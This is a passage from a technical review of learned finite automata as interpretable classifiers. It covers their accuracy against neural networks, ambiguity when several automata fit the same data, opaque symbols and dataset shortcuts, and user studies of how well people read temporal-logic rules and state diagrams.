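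The experiment also shows how much these comparisons depend on how well the networks are trained. When Bollig and colleagues restricted the LSTM to the last four events, the same input the 5-gram uses, it scored 2 to 11 points below the 5-gram on every log. The LSTM could in principle make the same predictions from that input, so it must have learned poorly. On artificial traces that repeat AAABBB, the unrestricted LSTM was right only 50% of the time, although LSTMs can learn such a pattern, while the 5-gram was almost perfect. A small gap between an automaton and a network may therefore mean that the automaton is good or that the network is badly trained.

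Weytjens and Weber (2026), in *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction*, compared much larger networks with an even simpler baseline. The baseline uses only the last event and predicts whatever most often followed it in the training data. It is in effect an automaton with one state per kind of event, so it has 18 to 324 states on their seven logs. The networks were LSTMs, transformers trained from scratch, and language models of up to 4 billion parameters fine-tuned on each log. They also received information that the baseline lacked, such as the time elapsed and who performed each step.

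The language models beat the baseline on only two of the seven logs, BPI12 and BPI17. Small transformers trained from scratch often did better than both. Weytjens and Weber point out that none of the earlier next-event prediction papers they cite included such a simple baseline, so nobody could tell how much the complicated models were adding. There is little to add on some logs, such as one where the five most common openings make up 58% of all the prediction problems.

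Which classifier does better can also depend on the measure. The language models had higher accuracy than the LSTMs overall, but the LSTMs mostly did better on macro-F1, which gives rare events the same weight as common ones. Someone auditing an intrusion detector cares a great deal about rare events. Shvo and colleagues' table gives only the overall percentage of correct labels, so it doesn't show whether DISC's extra mistakes fell on the rare classes.

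These results don't settle how much accuracy an automaton gives up as a classifier. The next event often depends on the last few, whereas the label of a whole trace can depend on an event hundreds of steps earlier. The language models were also small by the standards of 2026, and Weytjens and Weber replaced the models' vocabularies with arbitrary codes for the events. A model that read the original records as text might use information that no automaton contains, for example that one system call sends data and another only reads the clock.

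### Data that an automaton produced

Automata look best when the labels come from an automaton. When Umili and Capobianco used random automata to label the traces, DeepDFA labelled 99.9% to 100% of the test traces correctly. For targets with 30 states and three symbols, it found automata with 28 states on average. Automata that L* extracted from recurrent networks had 373 states on average for the same targets and were right only 62% of the time. Umili and Capobianco do not report the recurrent networks' own accuracy on these test traces, so the experiment can't show whether DeepDFA was better than the networks or only better than the extraction.

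With 1% of the labels flipped, an exact SAT learner ran out of memory on five of seven standard languages that need at most five states. On the other two, which need two and three states, it returned automata with 12 and 10 states and accuracies of 95% and 94%. DeepDFA still found the correct languages, and for one of them it did so with up to 15% of the labels wrong. In these tests the smaller automaton was also more accurate, because the larger one's extra states only encoded the wrong labels.

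Transformers can fall short on data from regular languages. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), they learned to continue traces from two such languages perfectly, but never got more than 98.3% of the symbols right on a third. An automaton for that third language makes no mistakes, but somebody has to know or learn the automaton first.

Supplying a known rule can improve accuracy considerably. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco trained several systems on sequences of one to five handwritten digits, labelled according to a temporal-logic rule, and tested them on sequences of 10 and 15 digits. A system that contained the rule as a fixed automaton, and only had to learn to recognise the digits, was more accurate than LSTMs, transformers and another type of recurrent network, all of which had to learn both the digits and the rule. This supports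 writing down known rules, but it doesn't show that learned automata are more accurate than networks, because the automaton was supplied, not learned.

### Whether the trade-off is a myth

None of these studies compares a learned automaton of readable size with a well-tuned large transformer or a current language model at labelling whole traces. The best direct evidence is still the 2020 comparison with a small LSTM. The size of the accuracy loss is therefore uncertain, and it could be larger than the table shows on data where better networks would find patterns the LSTM missed.

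Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data with meaningful features. She argues that many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. StarCraft, ALFRED, MIT-AR and most of the event logs are structured data with meaningful features. On MIT-AR the simplest model was the most accurate, but it was a table of frequencies, and a person who wants a readable classifier for such data should probably choose the table over an automaton. Rudin's argument supports interpretable models in general, so it is no reason to expect the accurate, simple model to be a finite automaton.

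Crystal Island, the malware data and BPI 2018 fit Rudin's claim less well. On each, the small or simple automata were 6 to 10 points behind an LSTM. A state machine did beat the LSTM on the malware data, but it was too large to read. Rudin could still be right, because DISC's solver may have missed a better automaton in its 15 minutes, or a different alphabet might allow one. But an auditor can only use an automaton that someone has found, and on these datasets the readable ones made more mistakes than the LSTM.

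An organisation considering an automaton can measure the loss in accuracy beforehand by training a network on the same traces and comparing the two on held-out data. This need not take long, as Weytjens and Weber's baseline trained in one or two seconds and their LSTMs in at most eleven minutes. If the network is much more accurate, it has found a pattern that the automaton lacks. Looking at the traces that only the network labels correctly may then suggest a missing symbol or a state limit that is too low.

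## What a readable automaton does not reveal

If an organisation accepts the loss of accuracy and lets an automaton make the decisions, the automaton seems by definition to be the whole classifier, and anyone with the diagram can work out what happens to any trace. But the diagram leaves out things an auditor usually needs to know, including how firmly the data support the automaton, what its symbols stand for, whether the pattern it relies on will last, and which label the user finally receives.

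### Several automata can fit the same data

Exactly two automata with two states fit the three-trace sample, in which b and aa are positive and ab is negative. State merging finds the one that accepts every trace with an even number of a's. The other starts in a rejecting state, and both symbols lead from there to an accepting state. From the accepting state, a keeps the automaton where it is and b returns it to the start.

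No third two-state automaton fits the examples. The symbol a must lead out of the start state, because otherwise ab would get the same answer as b. From the other state, a and b must lead to different states, because aa is positive and ab is negative. That leaves two options, and each determines the rest of the table.

| Trace | Label in the sample | Even number of a's | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
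| b | positive | accepts | accepts |
| aa | positive | accepts | accepts |
| ab | negative | rejects | rejects |
| a | none | rejects | accepts |
| ba | none | rejects | accepts |
| bb | none | accepts | rejects |

The two automata disagree on half of all traces of each length of one event or more. Replacing the first symbol of a trace with the other one changes the number of a's by one, so the even-a automaton's answer changes. The rival's answer stays the same, because both symbols lead from its start state to the same state. The automata therefore agree on one trace in each such pair and disagree on the other.

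RPNI would return the same even-a diagram if the rival had produced the labels. Someone who sees only the diagram could easily miss this and conclude that pairs of a's matter in the process that produced the data. The three traces are a characteristic sample for "an even number of a's", which guarantees only that RPNI finds this language if it is the true one.

Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016) distinguish minimal automata from smallest automata in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*. A minimal automaton has the fewest states of any automaton with the same language, while a smallest automaton has the fewest states of any that fits a given sample. A language has only one minimal automaton, apart from the numbering of the states, but a sample can have many smallest ones.

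Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016), in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, describe how to list every smallest automaton that fits a set of labelled traces. Whenever the SAT solver finds an automaton, their program adds a clause that excludes it and runs the solver again, until no more can be found. They tested this on random automata with 5 to 12 states and two symbols. More than one smallest automaton fit the traces in 77% to 100% of problems with five traces per state, and in 5% to 20% of problems with 25 traces per state.

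If no training trace uses an arrow, that arrow can lead anywhere without affecting the fit. Ulyantsev and colleagues turn every such arrow into a loop, so that their list doesn't fill up with automata that differ only in unused arrows. On a diagram, these loops look the same as loops that the data support. Printing how often the training traces used each arrow would help, and the learning tool FlexFringe already reports how often they visited each state, according to *State Frequency Estimation for Anomaly Detection* (2024). Counts don't help with the three-trace sample, though, because corresponding arrows in the two automata have identical counts.

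Labeling the trace a settles that case. A positive label leaves only the rival, and a negative label leaves only the even-a automaton. Giantamidis and Tripakis use training data that record an output after every event, so a record of aa would already include the output for a. Where people label only complete traces, somebody has to ask for the missing label. The trace they ask about need not be long, since two different automata with ten states each must disagree on some trace of at most 18 events, by a bound given in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*.

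*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) does this systematically for temporal-logic rules. Its program keeps every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far, then asks a person to label a trace that two of these formulas classify differently. In one example, a robot must deliver each object it picks up. The label for the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" shows whether a second pickup is allowed before the delivery. When the program compared all the remaining formulas, it identified all 36 target rules, starting from ten labelled traces and needing 6.2 more labels on average. However, the labels came from a simulated teacher that never made a mistake, not from a person. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a related method that converts candidate rules into automata and generates traces that show where they differ.

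*Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) discusses rules of the form "p holds within the first n steps". Without the size limit, no finite set of labelled traces can separate all of these from "p holds eventually", because n can exceed the length of the longest trace.

Predictions made by hand, verified rules and explanations of decisions are correct for whichever automaton the solver returned, because that automaton makes the decisions. But the auditor can't treat its diagram as a discovery about break-ins or malware.

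Neural networks have the same problem, since two training runs can produce networks that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. With small automata, one can list the alternatives that fit the data and compute a trace on which they disagree. I see no good objection to this defense of automata for exact learners, but it helps less with DISC, which tolerates errors. The alternatives then include every automaton that makes about as few mistakes, and nobody has a practical way to list those.

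### Symbols whose meaning is hidden

How much a reader learns from an arrow labelled "door" depends on the program that decides what counts as a door. In *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024), that program is a neural network. An agent has to visit a pickaxe, lava and a door, in any order, on a grid that also contains a gem. The automaton for this task is given, and the network learns to turn pictures of the grid into symbols. The pictures are unlabelled, and the network's only feedback is a reward that depends on how many of the three things the agent has visited.

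A network that calls the lava "door" and the door "lava" gets the right reward on every route, because the order of the visits doesn't matter. Umili and colleagues call such a renaming an unremovable reasoning shortcut, since no amount of data of the same kind can exclude it. Counting the correct naming, this task has 24 renamings that never change the automaton's output. The pickaxe, the lava and the door can exchange their names in six ways, and the gem and the empty cell, which don't affect the task, can each have either of their two names.

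Other tasks rule out more renamings. Of the 3,125 possible renamings of five symbols, about 27 remained on average in one group of tasks and six in a harder group. In the login automaton, only the correct naming remains. The trace ffx must still be a break-in, which fixes the names of f and x, and s can't take either name because ffs and sfx are not break-ins.

These shortcuts occur more generally in systems that combine neural networks with logic, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) is an introduction to them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives an addition task with four digits in which eight different one-to-one assignments of digits satisfy every constraint.

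Symbols can also be obscure when no neural network is involved. *ENCODE* (Cao, Blaise and colleagues, 2022) learns state machines from summaries of network connections. It groups the values of each measurement by how often they occur and which values come before and after them, not by size. In the paper's worked example, connections of 64 and 977 bytes get the same code, while 3,149 and 3,169 bytes get different ones. Each symbol is a sequence of four codes, for the protocol, bytes, packets and duration. Most people could follow an arrow with such a label without being able to explain what the label means.

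Cao and colleagues had good reason to use these codes, because their models detected attacks much better with them than with plain ranges of values. But they computed the codes from the training and test records together, so the advantage may be smaller on new traffic. Still, the result suggests that a more readable alphabet can reduce accuracy even if the automaton stays the same size.

When the symbols are opaque, a verified rule is a fact only about the symbols. "Every flagged session contains an export" then means only that every flagged session contains an event the detector calls an export. Explanations of single decisions remain more useful because they identify positions in the trace. If the third event was decisive, the auditor can examine the original record or picture for that event.

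The best defence of automata here is that they let an auditor check the symbols separately from the rules about their order. The auditor can use labelled pictures to test whether a detector recognises doors, which is much easier than checking a classifier of whole sequences. Umili and colleagues' algorithm also lists the surviving renamings, usually in under a second, so the auditor knows which symbols need labels of their own. When the inputs are numbers, their conversion into symbols can be readable too. *Enhancing Automata Learning with Statistical Machine Learning* (2024) uses a small decision tree to convert the number of connections into a few levels before learning the automaton, and anyone can inspect the tree's thresholds.

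### Shortcuts in the training data

Even when the symbols are clear and there is plenty of data, an automaton may rely on a pattern that won't last. In Shvo and colleagues' simulated office, the exit automaton can output yes early, at hallway H3, only because everyone in the training data took a shortest route.

Shvo and colleagues also describe a person who leaves office B, wanders through H3, H2 and H1, and gets coffee. They present this trace as a success because the coffee automaton accepts it, although no such detour appeared in its training data. But the exit automaton would accept the same trace at its second event. Neither diagram shows the assumption about shortest routes.

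CTU-13 is a widely used collection of normal and malicious network traffic. Its makers ran the malware on virtual machines with Windows XP, which by default takes temporary port numbers from 1025 to 5000. Cao and colleagues found that the three most common source ports in the malicious traffic were 2077, 1025 and 2079. A classifier that used the source port would partly be detecting the virtual machines instead of the attacks. It would also do well on held-out data from the same collection, so an accuracy test wouldn't expose the mistake.

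An automaton learned from these ports might have an arrow to "malicious" labelled "port between 1025 and 5000". A reader would understand the arrow but still not know whether to object to it, since some malware does use particular ports. Cao and colleagues recognised the problem because they knew how the operating system assigns ports and plotted the ports for both kinds of traffic. They then left ports out of the alphabet.

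Prediction, verification and explanation still work in such cases, and an explanation may lead the auditor straight to the suspicious event. An auditor can also correct the automaton, but only after somebody has judged the pattern. In the office, requiring the person to reach the exit before the automaton outputs yes would remove the false alarm on the detour, but also the early warning that was the reason for using this automaton.

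Advocates' strongest reply is that a neural network could rely on H3 just as heavily, and the auditor might never find out. The automaton shows this dependence on an arrow, where a person who knows the building can question it.

### One label from many automata

DISC's classifier for household activities consists of 14 small automata. Someone could read all 14 diagrams and still not know which activity the classifier will report, because a probability formula combines the automata's outputs to choose the label. Before normalisation, each activity has only two possible scores, one if its automaton accepts and one if it rejects. The classifier reports the activity with the highest score. The table shows three activities with invented rates.

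| Activity | Share of traces | Accepts own traces | Accepts other traces | Score if it accepts | Score if it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing dishes | 50% | 70% | 10% | 3.50 | 0.17 |
| Preparing dinner | 40% | 60% | 20% | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Taking medication | 10% | 50% | 30% | 0.17 | 0.07 |

This classifier never reports "taking medication". Even when only the medication automaton accepts a trace, medication scores 0.17 and dinner scores 0.20. A person who studied the medication diagram would learn exactly which traces the automaton accepts, but the classifier would not label any of them "taking medication".

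Because the scores are fixed, an auditor can rewrite the formula as a short list, provided that each automaton accepts its own class more often than the others. The class with the highest rejection score is the default. A class whose acceptance score is below the default's rejection score can't win, so the auditor leaves it out. The remaining classes are listed from highest acceptance score to lowest, and the label is the first one whose automaton accepts, or the default if none does. In the example, the classifier becomes "washing dishes if the dishes automaton accepts, otherwise preparing dinner". With 14 activities, there are 16,384 combinations of answers, but the list has at most 14 lines and a default.

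The list also shows which rules are easy to verify. A trace can get a label other than the default only if that label's automaton accepts it. So if every trace that the dishes automaton accepts involves the sink, every trace labelled "washing dishes" does too, and the auditor can prove this from that one diagram. Proving that certain traces must get a label is harder, because the auditor also has to show that every automaton higher on the list rejects them. Deciding whether any trace gets the default label can be as hard as Kozen's problem of finding a trace that many automata all accept.

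Explaining a label also gets harder when several models vote on it. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studied such groups of models. For a single decision tree, checking whether certain features guarantee the decision is fast. For a group of trees, the check is coNP-complete, even if every tree is tiny. It is tractable if there are only a few trees, but hard with just two linear models. The paper did not study automata, but the check should also be tractable for a few small automata, since the product of two or three of them is still small.

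One way to avoid the problem is to learn a Moore machine, a single automaton whose states carry the class labels, so that one diagram shows the final label. Giantamidis and Tripakis compared learning a Moore machine directly with learning several automata that each supply one bit of the output, and the direct method did better. However, the direct method has to fit every training label, which is a serious drawback with noisy household sensors, and the single machine may need as many states as the product of the separate automata.

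Some tasks don't need a single label. Shvo and colleagues also tested DISC on a simulated kitchen, where a person may pursue several of seven goals at once, such as making toast and coffee. There they dropped the probability formula and reported every goal whose automaton accepted the trace, so each diagram was the whole classifier for its goal. Accuracy was similar to an LSTM's.

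## How well people read automata and formal rules

Even a complete diagram helps an auditor only if the auditor reads it correctly. The argument's third premise is that people can read the automaton and notice errors in it, which only experiments with people can test. Shvo and colleagues left such experiments to a separate paper. No published study appears to have given people automata learned from labelled traces and measured how many faults they found. The closest result comes from software engineering, where Said and colleagues showed in 2019 that state machines extracted from C code help people understand embedded software, according to *Transformation- and Pattern-based State Machine Mining*.

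Other evidence has to come from related tasks, in which people read temporal-logic rules, engineers' state diagrams, or other models that are supposed to be transparent. Each task differs somewhat from reading a learned automaton, so it takes some judgement to decide how well its results apply.

### One trace and all traces

Reading an automaton can mean simulating it on a single trace, which only requires following arrows, or judging what it does on all traces, which an auditor needs to do before approving it. A person may simulate fifty traces correctly and still not notice that, because of the loop for s in q2, a successful login doesn't cancel the earlier failures.

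A reader can judge all traces by hand without trying them one at a time. The reader writes down what each state means, then checks for every arrow that the meaning still holds after the step. The login automaton has 12 arrows, so this takes 12 small checks. An automaton with ten states and twenty symbols needs 200. A temporal-logic formula has no such list of steps, so automata might be easier to judge than formulas. This hasn't been tested, because the experiments on judging all behaviours used formulas, English text and decision trees, but no state diagrams.

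### People who approved faulty rules

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports the most direct test of such judgements. Its 62 participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a rule in signal temporal logic that restricted the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants judged whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. They could call the rule valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

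Participants got 45% right on average. Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33%, so they had understood something. However, answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the rules were valid.

Participants were usually right about valid rules, but usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan, found it, and stopped. But one winning trace doesn't show that blue wins in every trace the rule allows. Mistaking a faulty rule for a valid one is the worse kind of error in an audit, because the faulty rule gets approved.

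Participants saw each rule as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their scores, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain those scores. Rule length, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, made no significant difference either, although Siu and colleagues think stronger influences may have masked an effect.

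Participants who were more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). The thirteen who were familiar with these methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing by asking them how sure they were. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

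Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited relevant work from the social sciences, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. Siu told MIT News (2023) that such claims may hold in a narrow, theoretical way but fail when people have to check real systems.

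This result may not fully apply to automata, because the participants had to understand a game and its geometry as well as a rule, all in one session, while an auditor who knows the company's servers starts with an advantage. But the task has the same form as an audit question. "Does every plan that obeys this rule win?" and "Does every flagged session contain an export?" are both inclusion questions. The experiment shows that a precise meaning and a modest size, the two properties that advocates of automata usually point to, are not enough to make a model readable, although it doesn't show that people would do equally badly with a four-state diagram.

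### Practice with examples

If people stop at the first example that works, researchers could make them produce more. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried this with 55 participants and a similar game, in which an agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to an opponent. The only answers this time were valid and invalid, so guessing gives 50%. Each participant judged ten rules of 43 to 97 symbols.

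One group only had to answer, while the other two had to draw paths first. They had to draw three paths that obeyed the rule and won before calling it valid, or one path that obeyed it and lost before calling it invalid. Drawing the losing path amounts to finding a witness by hand. In one of the two drawing groups, software checked whether each path obeyed the rule.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
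|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy averaged 65% overall and did not differ significantly between the groups. All three groups did better than chance, but Hurley and colleagues say this accuracy would be unacceptable for most real uses. The figures exclude eight people who gave up and four in a separate think-aloud exercise, so they may slightly overstate accuracy.

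In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths participants drew broke the rule they were supposed to follow, so many participants had trouble even with single examples. For valid rules, correct answers usually came with paths that followed the rule. For faulty rules, wrong answers were more likely than correct ones to come with such paths. This makes sense because a person could draw three winning paths that followed the rule and never think of the losing one. It also suggests that some participants rejected a faulty rule for a bad reason, using a losing path that the rule did not allow.

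One participant used a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught. A program searches for a witness in the same way, and Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases. They also wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better than experts in logic.

The tendency to approve did not reappear in this experiment, where a rule's validity did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. Siu and colleagues cite older work on the specification language Z in which it did appear. So the bias is probably real but depends on the task, though the smaller number of participants in 2024 could also have hidden it. The 45% and 65% figures can't be compared directly because the number of possible answers differed.

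### How people misread temporal logic

An auditor who doesn't trust people to read the automaton can check it against formal rules instead, but someone has to write those rules and someone else usually has to read them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people do both. Their project began at a research talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic and nobody in the audience noticed, including people who knew the logic.

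They tested students in a university logic course and researchers who had used the logic before. The table gives the share of wrong translations.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| From English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

People wrote their own answers, so they could get almost none right by chance. They made errors about twice as often when writing a rule as when reading one, and the researchers got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong.

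The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For example, the rule that no successful login comes immediately before an export needs "always" at the front. Without it, the formula restricts only the first two events. The trace ffsx breaks the rule but satisfies that formula, because its first event is a failed login.

When reading rules, many people misunderstood "until". "No export until a successful login" sounds as though it permits a session with no exports and no logins. In the logic, the rule also requires an eventual successful login, so a session of two failed attempts breaks it. About half of the 57 students, nine of the eleven later students, and two researchers made this mistake.

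Greenman and colleagues also asked yes/no questions about whether a particular trace satisfied a formula. They found signs of a misconception in 82 of 728 answers (about 11%), and in four of the researchers' 116 answers. People are evidently much better at judging one trace than all of them, although guessing would get half of these questions right and the traces were only five steps long. Siu and colleagues later reanalysed these answers and found that people had more trouble recognising traces that broke a formula than traces that satisfied it. In the last and smallest group, correct answers about traces that broke the formula did not significantly outnumber wrong ones.

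Training helps, but perhaps less than hoped. In the older research on Z, short courses improved people's ability to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly, and years of experience best predicted accuracy. In a study of students taking a course on specification, accuracy fell as questions depended more on what the specification implied, from 89% for symbols to 79% for logical implications and 63% for incomplete operations.

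### State diagrams

None of the experiments so far used a picture of states and arrows. Hammerschmidt and colleagues think such pictures are "accessible to a wide audience". Researchers have tested this to some extent with UML statecharts, a standard kind of state diagram in software engineering. A statechart can have conditions and activities attached to its states and arrows, and composite states, which are boxes that contain a smaller diagram.

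*Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states* (Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues, 2009) reports five experiments in which 284 students and professionals worked with diagrams of 10 to 25 states. DISC's automata are no larger than these, but the state machines that outperform it on the malware data are far larger.

In the first two experiments, 233 students answered questions about simple state diagrams of a cash machine and a phone call. They correctly answered 90% to 97% of the questions about moving between states. This is good evidence that people can follow a state diagram step by step, even second-year students who had barely used one before. The later experiments asked harder questions, and average scores ranged from 64% to 95%.

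In the experiment with 24 professionals, participants studied a diagram of a digital watch and answered questions about it. Then, without the diagram, they filled in the blanks in a description of the watch and solved six tasks that required applying what they had learned. They filled in 78% to 89% of the blanks correctly but solved only 26% to 37% of the tasks. They evidently remembered much of the diagram, so forgetting is unlikely to be the only reason for the low task scores. The tests differed in difficulty, and an auditor would have the diagram at hand, so the results are weaker evidence about audits than about the difference between recalling a model and reasoning with it.

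The size of a diagram affects how well people understand it. In an earlier experiment by the same group, with 20 diagrams, the constructs that most influenced understanding were simple states, transitions, conditions on transitions and activities. A learned DFA has only states and transitions, which makes it simpler than a statechart of the same size. But the number of transitions in a DFA grows with the alphabet, so its diagram can be crowded even when it has few states.

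When Cruz-Lemus and colleagues combined all five experiments, they found that people understood diagrams slightly less well, by about a third of a standard deviation, if states were grouped into composite states. They had expected the grouping to help. In an earlier study with 38 students, a flat diagram was also easier than diagrams with one or two levels of nesting.

The professionals were an exception, scoring 75% with composite states and 64% without. The paper first reports this difference as highly significant, but its combined analysis finds it not significant (p = 0.088), which fits the reported averages and spreads much better. It is therefore unclear whether grouping states helps experienced readers. Anyone who draws boxes around groups of states to make a large learned automaton readable should first test the result on its intended readers.

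### Errors in building automata

Computer science students construct small automata as exercises, and their mistakes show what people get wrong about automata. D'Antoni, Kini and colleagues, in *How Can Automatic Feedback Help Students Construct Automata?*, used an online tool to collect thousands of attempts at such exercises. When students had to draw an automaton that accepts strings containing "ba" exactly twice, at least 73 drew the same wrong automaton, which accepts strings containing "ba" at least twice.

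That automaton handles baba correctly but fails on bababa, so a student who tested only short strings would miss the error. These students had drawn every state and arrow themselves and knew what the automaton was supposed to do, advantages that an auditor of a learned automaton lacks, yet they still did not see what it did on longer strings.

At a university in Iceland, 204 students used the tool for eight problems. They submitted 10,710 attempts, of which 8,166 were wrong, or about five wrong attempts per student for each problem. This means that automata are less intuitive to newcomers than their simple definition suggests. It doesn't mean that people misread automata three-quarters of the time, because the students were constructing automata, which is harder than reading them, and could retry without penalty.

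In *Exploring Error Types in Formal Languages Among Students of Upper Secondary Education* (2024), Schmellenkamp, Stanglmair and colleagues observed 16 pupils at a German school. The pupils correctly named a string that met a description in 343 of 757 attempts. Some errors came from confusing the formal rules with knowledge of the real world. The research on Z had found the same in trained computer scientists, who reasoned less logically when a specification referred to real things. This is a problem for automata, because meaningful symbols are supposed to make them readable. A label such as "export" lets an auditor recognise an event, but the auditor may then assume that the automaton treats it as a sensible detector would, instead of following the arrow.

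Teaching can reduce some of these difficulties. Henry, Dumas and colleagues (2022, *Student misconceptions about finite state machines*) gave students the same questionnaire five times during a course. The students' answers changed clearly after two lectures and settled after the practical work. An organisation that relies on people to read automata should probably budget for training and a test at the end.

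### Transparent models and missed mistakes

In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments with 3,800 participants suggesting that seeing a model's internals can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. The models were otherwise equivalent.

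People who saw the inside of the two-feature model predicted its output better, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw inside a model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information overloaded them.

Being able to predict a decision by hand did not make participants better at noticing that the decision was wrong. These two tasks tend to be treated together in arguments for automata. The study is only indirect evidence about automata, because it used a table of coefficients instead of a state diagram and participants were estimating prices rather than looking for faults.

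Readers can also infer more from a model than it specifies. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a 2023 user study of explanations for logistic regression and decision trees, participants answered four questions about information the explanations contained and four about information they left unspecified. The subtitle calls this problem "over-interpreting unspecified information". Learned automata make this mistake easy because their diagrams don't show which arrows the training data support.

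Published accuracy figures may also overstate how well ordinary readers do. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) recruited 600 people for six experiments on the size and complexity of explanations, but analysed only the 452 who had answered a set of practice questions correctly. Some of the others were probably not paying attention, but a company can't assume that everybody who signs off a classifier would have passed.

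### Letting programs check and people judge

Advocates of automata have a good reply to most of this. A program can check all traces exactly, so nobody needs to judge them all by eye. The program searches for a witness, and a person only has to judge that one concrete trace, which people do well. If someone had written down what winning means in the capture-the-flag game, a program could have answered the participants' question.

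Witnesses need some explanation too, at least when they come from industrial tools. For *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) asked 41 engineers at the car supplier Bosch about formal verification. Thirty-four thought formal methods were usable in real development work, but many found the notation and the results hard to understand. The researchers had also built a program that names the components and requirements involved in a model checker's witness and highlights the steps and variables where things go wrong. Thirteen engineers with some background in formal methods tried it, and most said they understood the problem better and faster than from the raw output.

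The Bosch study was small, had no control group, and mainly recorded opinions. In the experiments on temporal logic, people preferred English text but did no better with it, so their opinions were a poor guide to their performance. The Bosch study is therefore evidence that engineers would welcome explained witnesses, but only weak evidence that the explanations would help them find more faults.

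D'Antoni and colleagues measured behaviour in an experiment that randomly assigned 377 students to three kinds of feedback on wrong automata. One group learned only that the answer was wrong, a second also received a counterexample, and a third received hints, such as a description of what the automaton actually accepts or advice to check the arrows out of a certain state.

| Feedback | Time to solve a problem after the first attempt | Practice problems abandoned |
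|---|---|---|
| Wrong, nothing more | 394 seconds | 44% |
| Counterexample | 245 seconds | 27% |
| Hint | 264 seconds | 33% |

Counterexamples and hints both saved students time and kept them working. Neither significantly changed the number of attempts or how much grades improved. All groups scored about 9.7 out of 10 on a final problem, which was probably too easy to reveal a difference. The students were also correcting their own automata to meet a known goal, whereas an auditor examines someone else's and may have to work out the goal.

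Whether a counterexample helped depended on the mistake. For one wrong automaton, 81% of the students who saw a counterexample got the next attempt completely right, compared with 27% of those who saw a hint, though each group had only eleven students. The hint described the accepted strings as those in which "every symbol after the last occurrence of a is an a", which is correct but rather hard to understand. For the automaton that accepted strings containing "ba" at least twice, 45% of the next attempts were correct whether students saw the counterexample bababa or only a message that their answer was wrong, compared with 50% when they saw a hint describing what the automaton accepted. One student liked learning "what my DFA did instead of what I thought it did".

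D'Antoni and colleagues warn that a student may treat a counterexample as a special case and repair only that string. An auditor could likewise repair only ffsx and leave ffssx, which has the same fault, unrepaired. The program would find ffssx at once in a second check against the rule.

That safety net works only if the rule is right. The researchers who took part in Greenman and colleagues' study got 28% of their formulas wrong, and a safety engineer at Bosch pointed out that writing correct specifications is the harder part. Hurley and colleagues add that the things people care about most, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists", are often the hardest to write down. Their experiment used winning the game as a stand-in for such an intention.

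Even without a rule, a program can choose what people look at. Hurley and colleagues propose showing people cases that only just satisfy a specification. Siu and colleagues propose asking people which of several specifications is right, instead of whether a single one is, so that a tendency to say yes can't bias the answers. They also suggest showing examples next to the specification. All three ideas are plausible but still need testing.

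ProofChecker, a teaching tool described by D'Antoni and colleagues, comes closest to the arrow-by-arrow method. Students write next to each state which strings should lead there. For an automaton with n states, the program then generates every string of up to n + 2 symbols and reports any that end in the wrong state. If an auditor of the login automaton wrote "two failures in a row, and no successful login since" next to q2, the program would report the string ffs.

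## What audits of learned automata have found

By examining learned automata outside the laboratory, researchers have found serious faults, mostly in software that encrypts internet traffic. In nearly all these cases, the automaton describes an existing program. The learning algorithm could send that program any sequence and observe the response, instead of relying on a fixed set of labelled traces. The program continued to make the decisions and the automaton was a surrogate for it, so anyone who finds a fault in the diagram has to confirm it by running the program.

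These cases are still the best evidence on whether reading automata is worthwhile, because the readers were looking for faults that nobody had planted, in products that people used.

### Nine implementations of TLS

The TLS protocol secures web traffic. Before exchanging data, a browser and a server perform a handshake in which they agree on keys and the server normally proves its identity. The specification describes the handshake mainly in prose, so programmers must work out for themselves what should happen if messages arrive in the wrong order.

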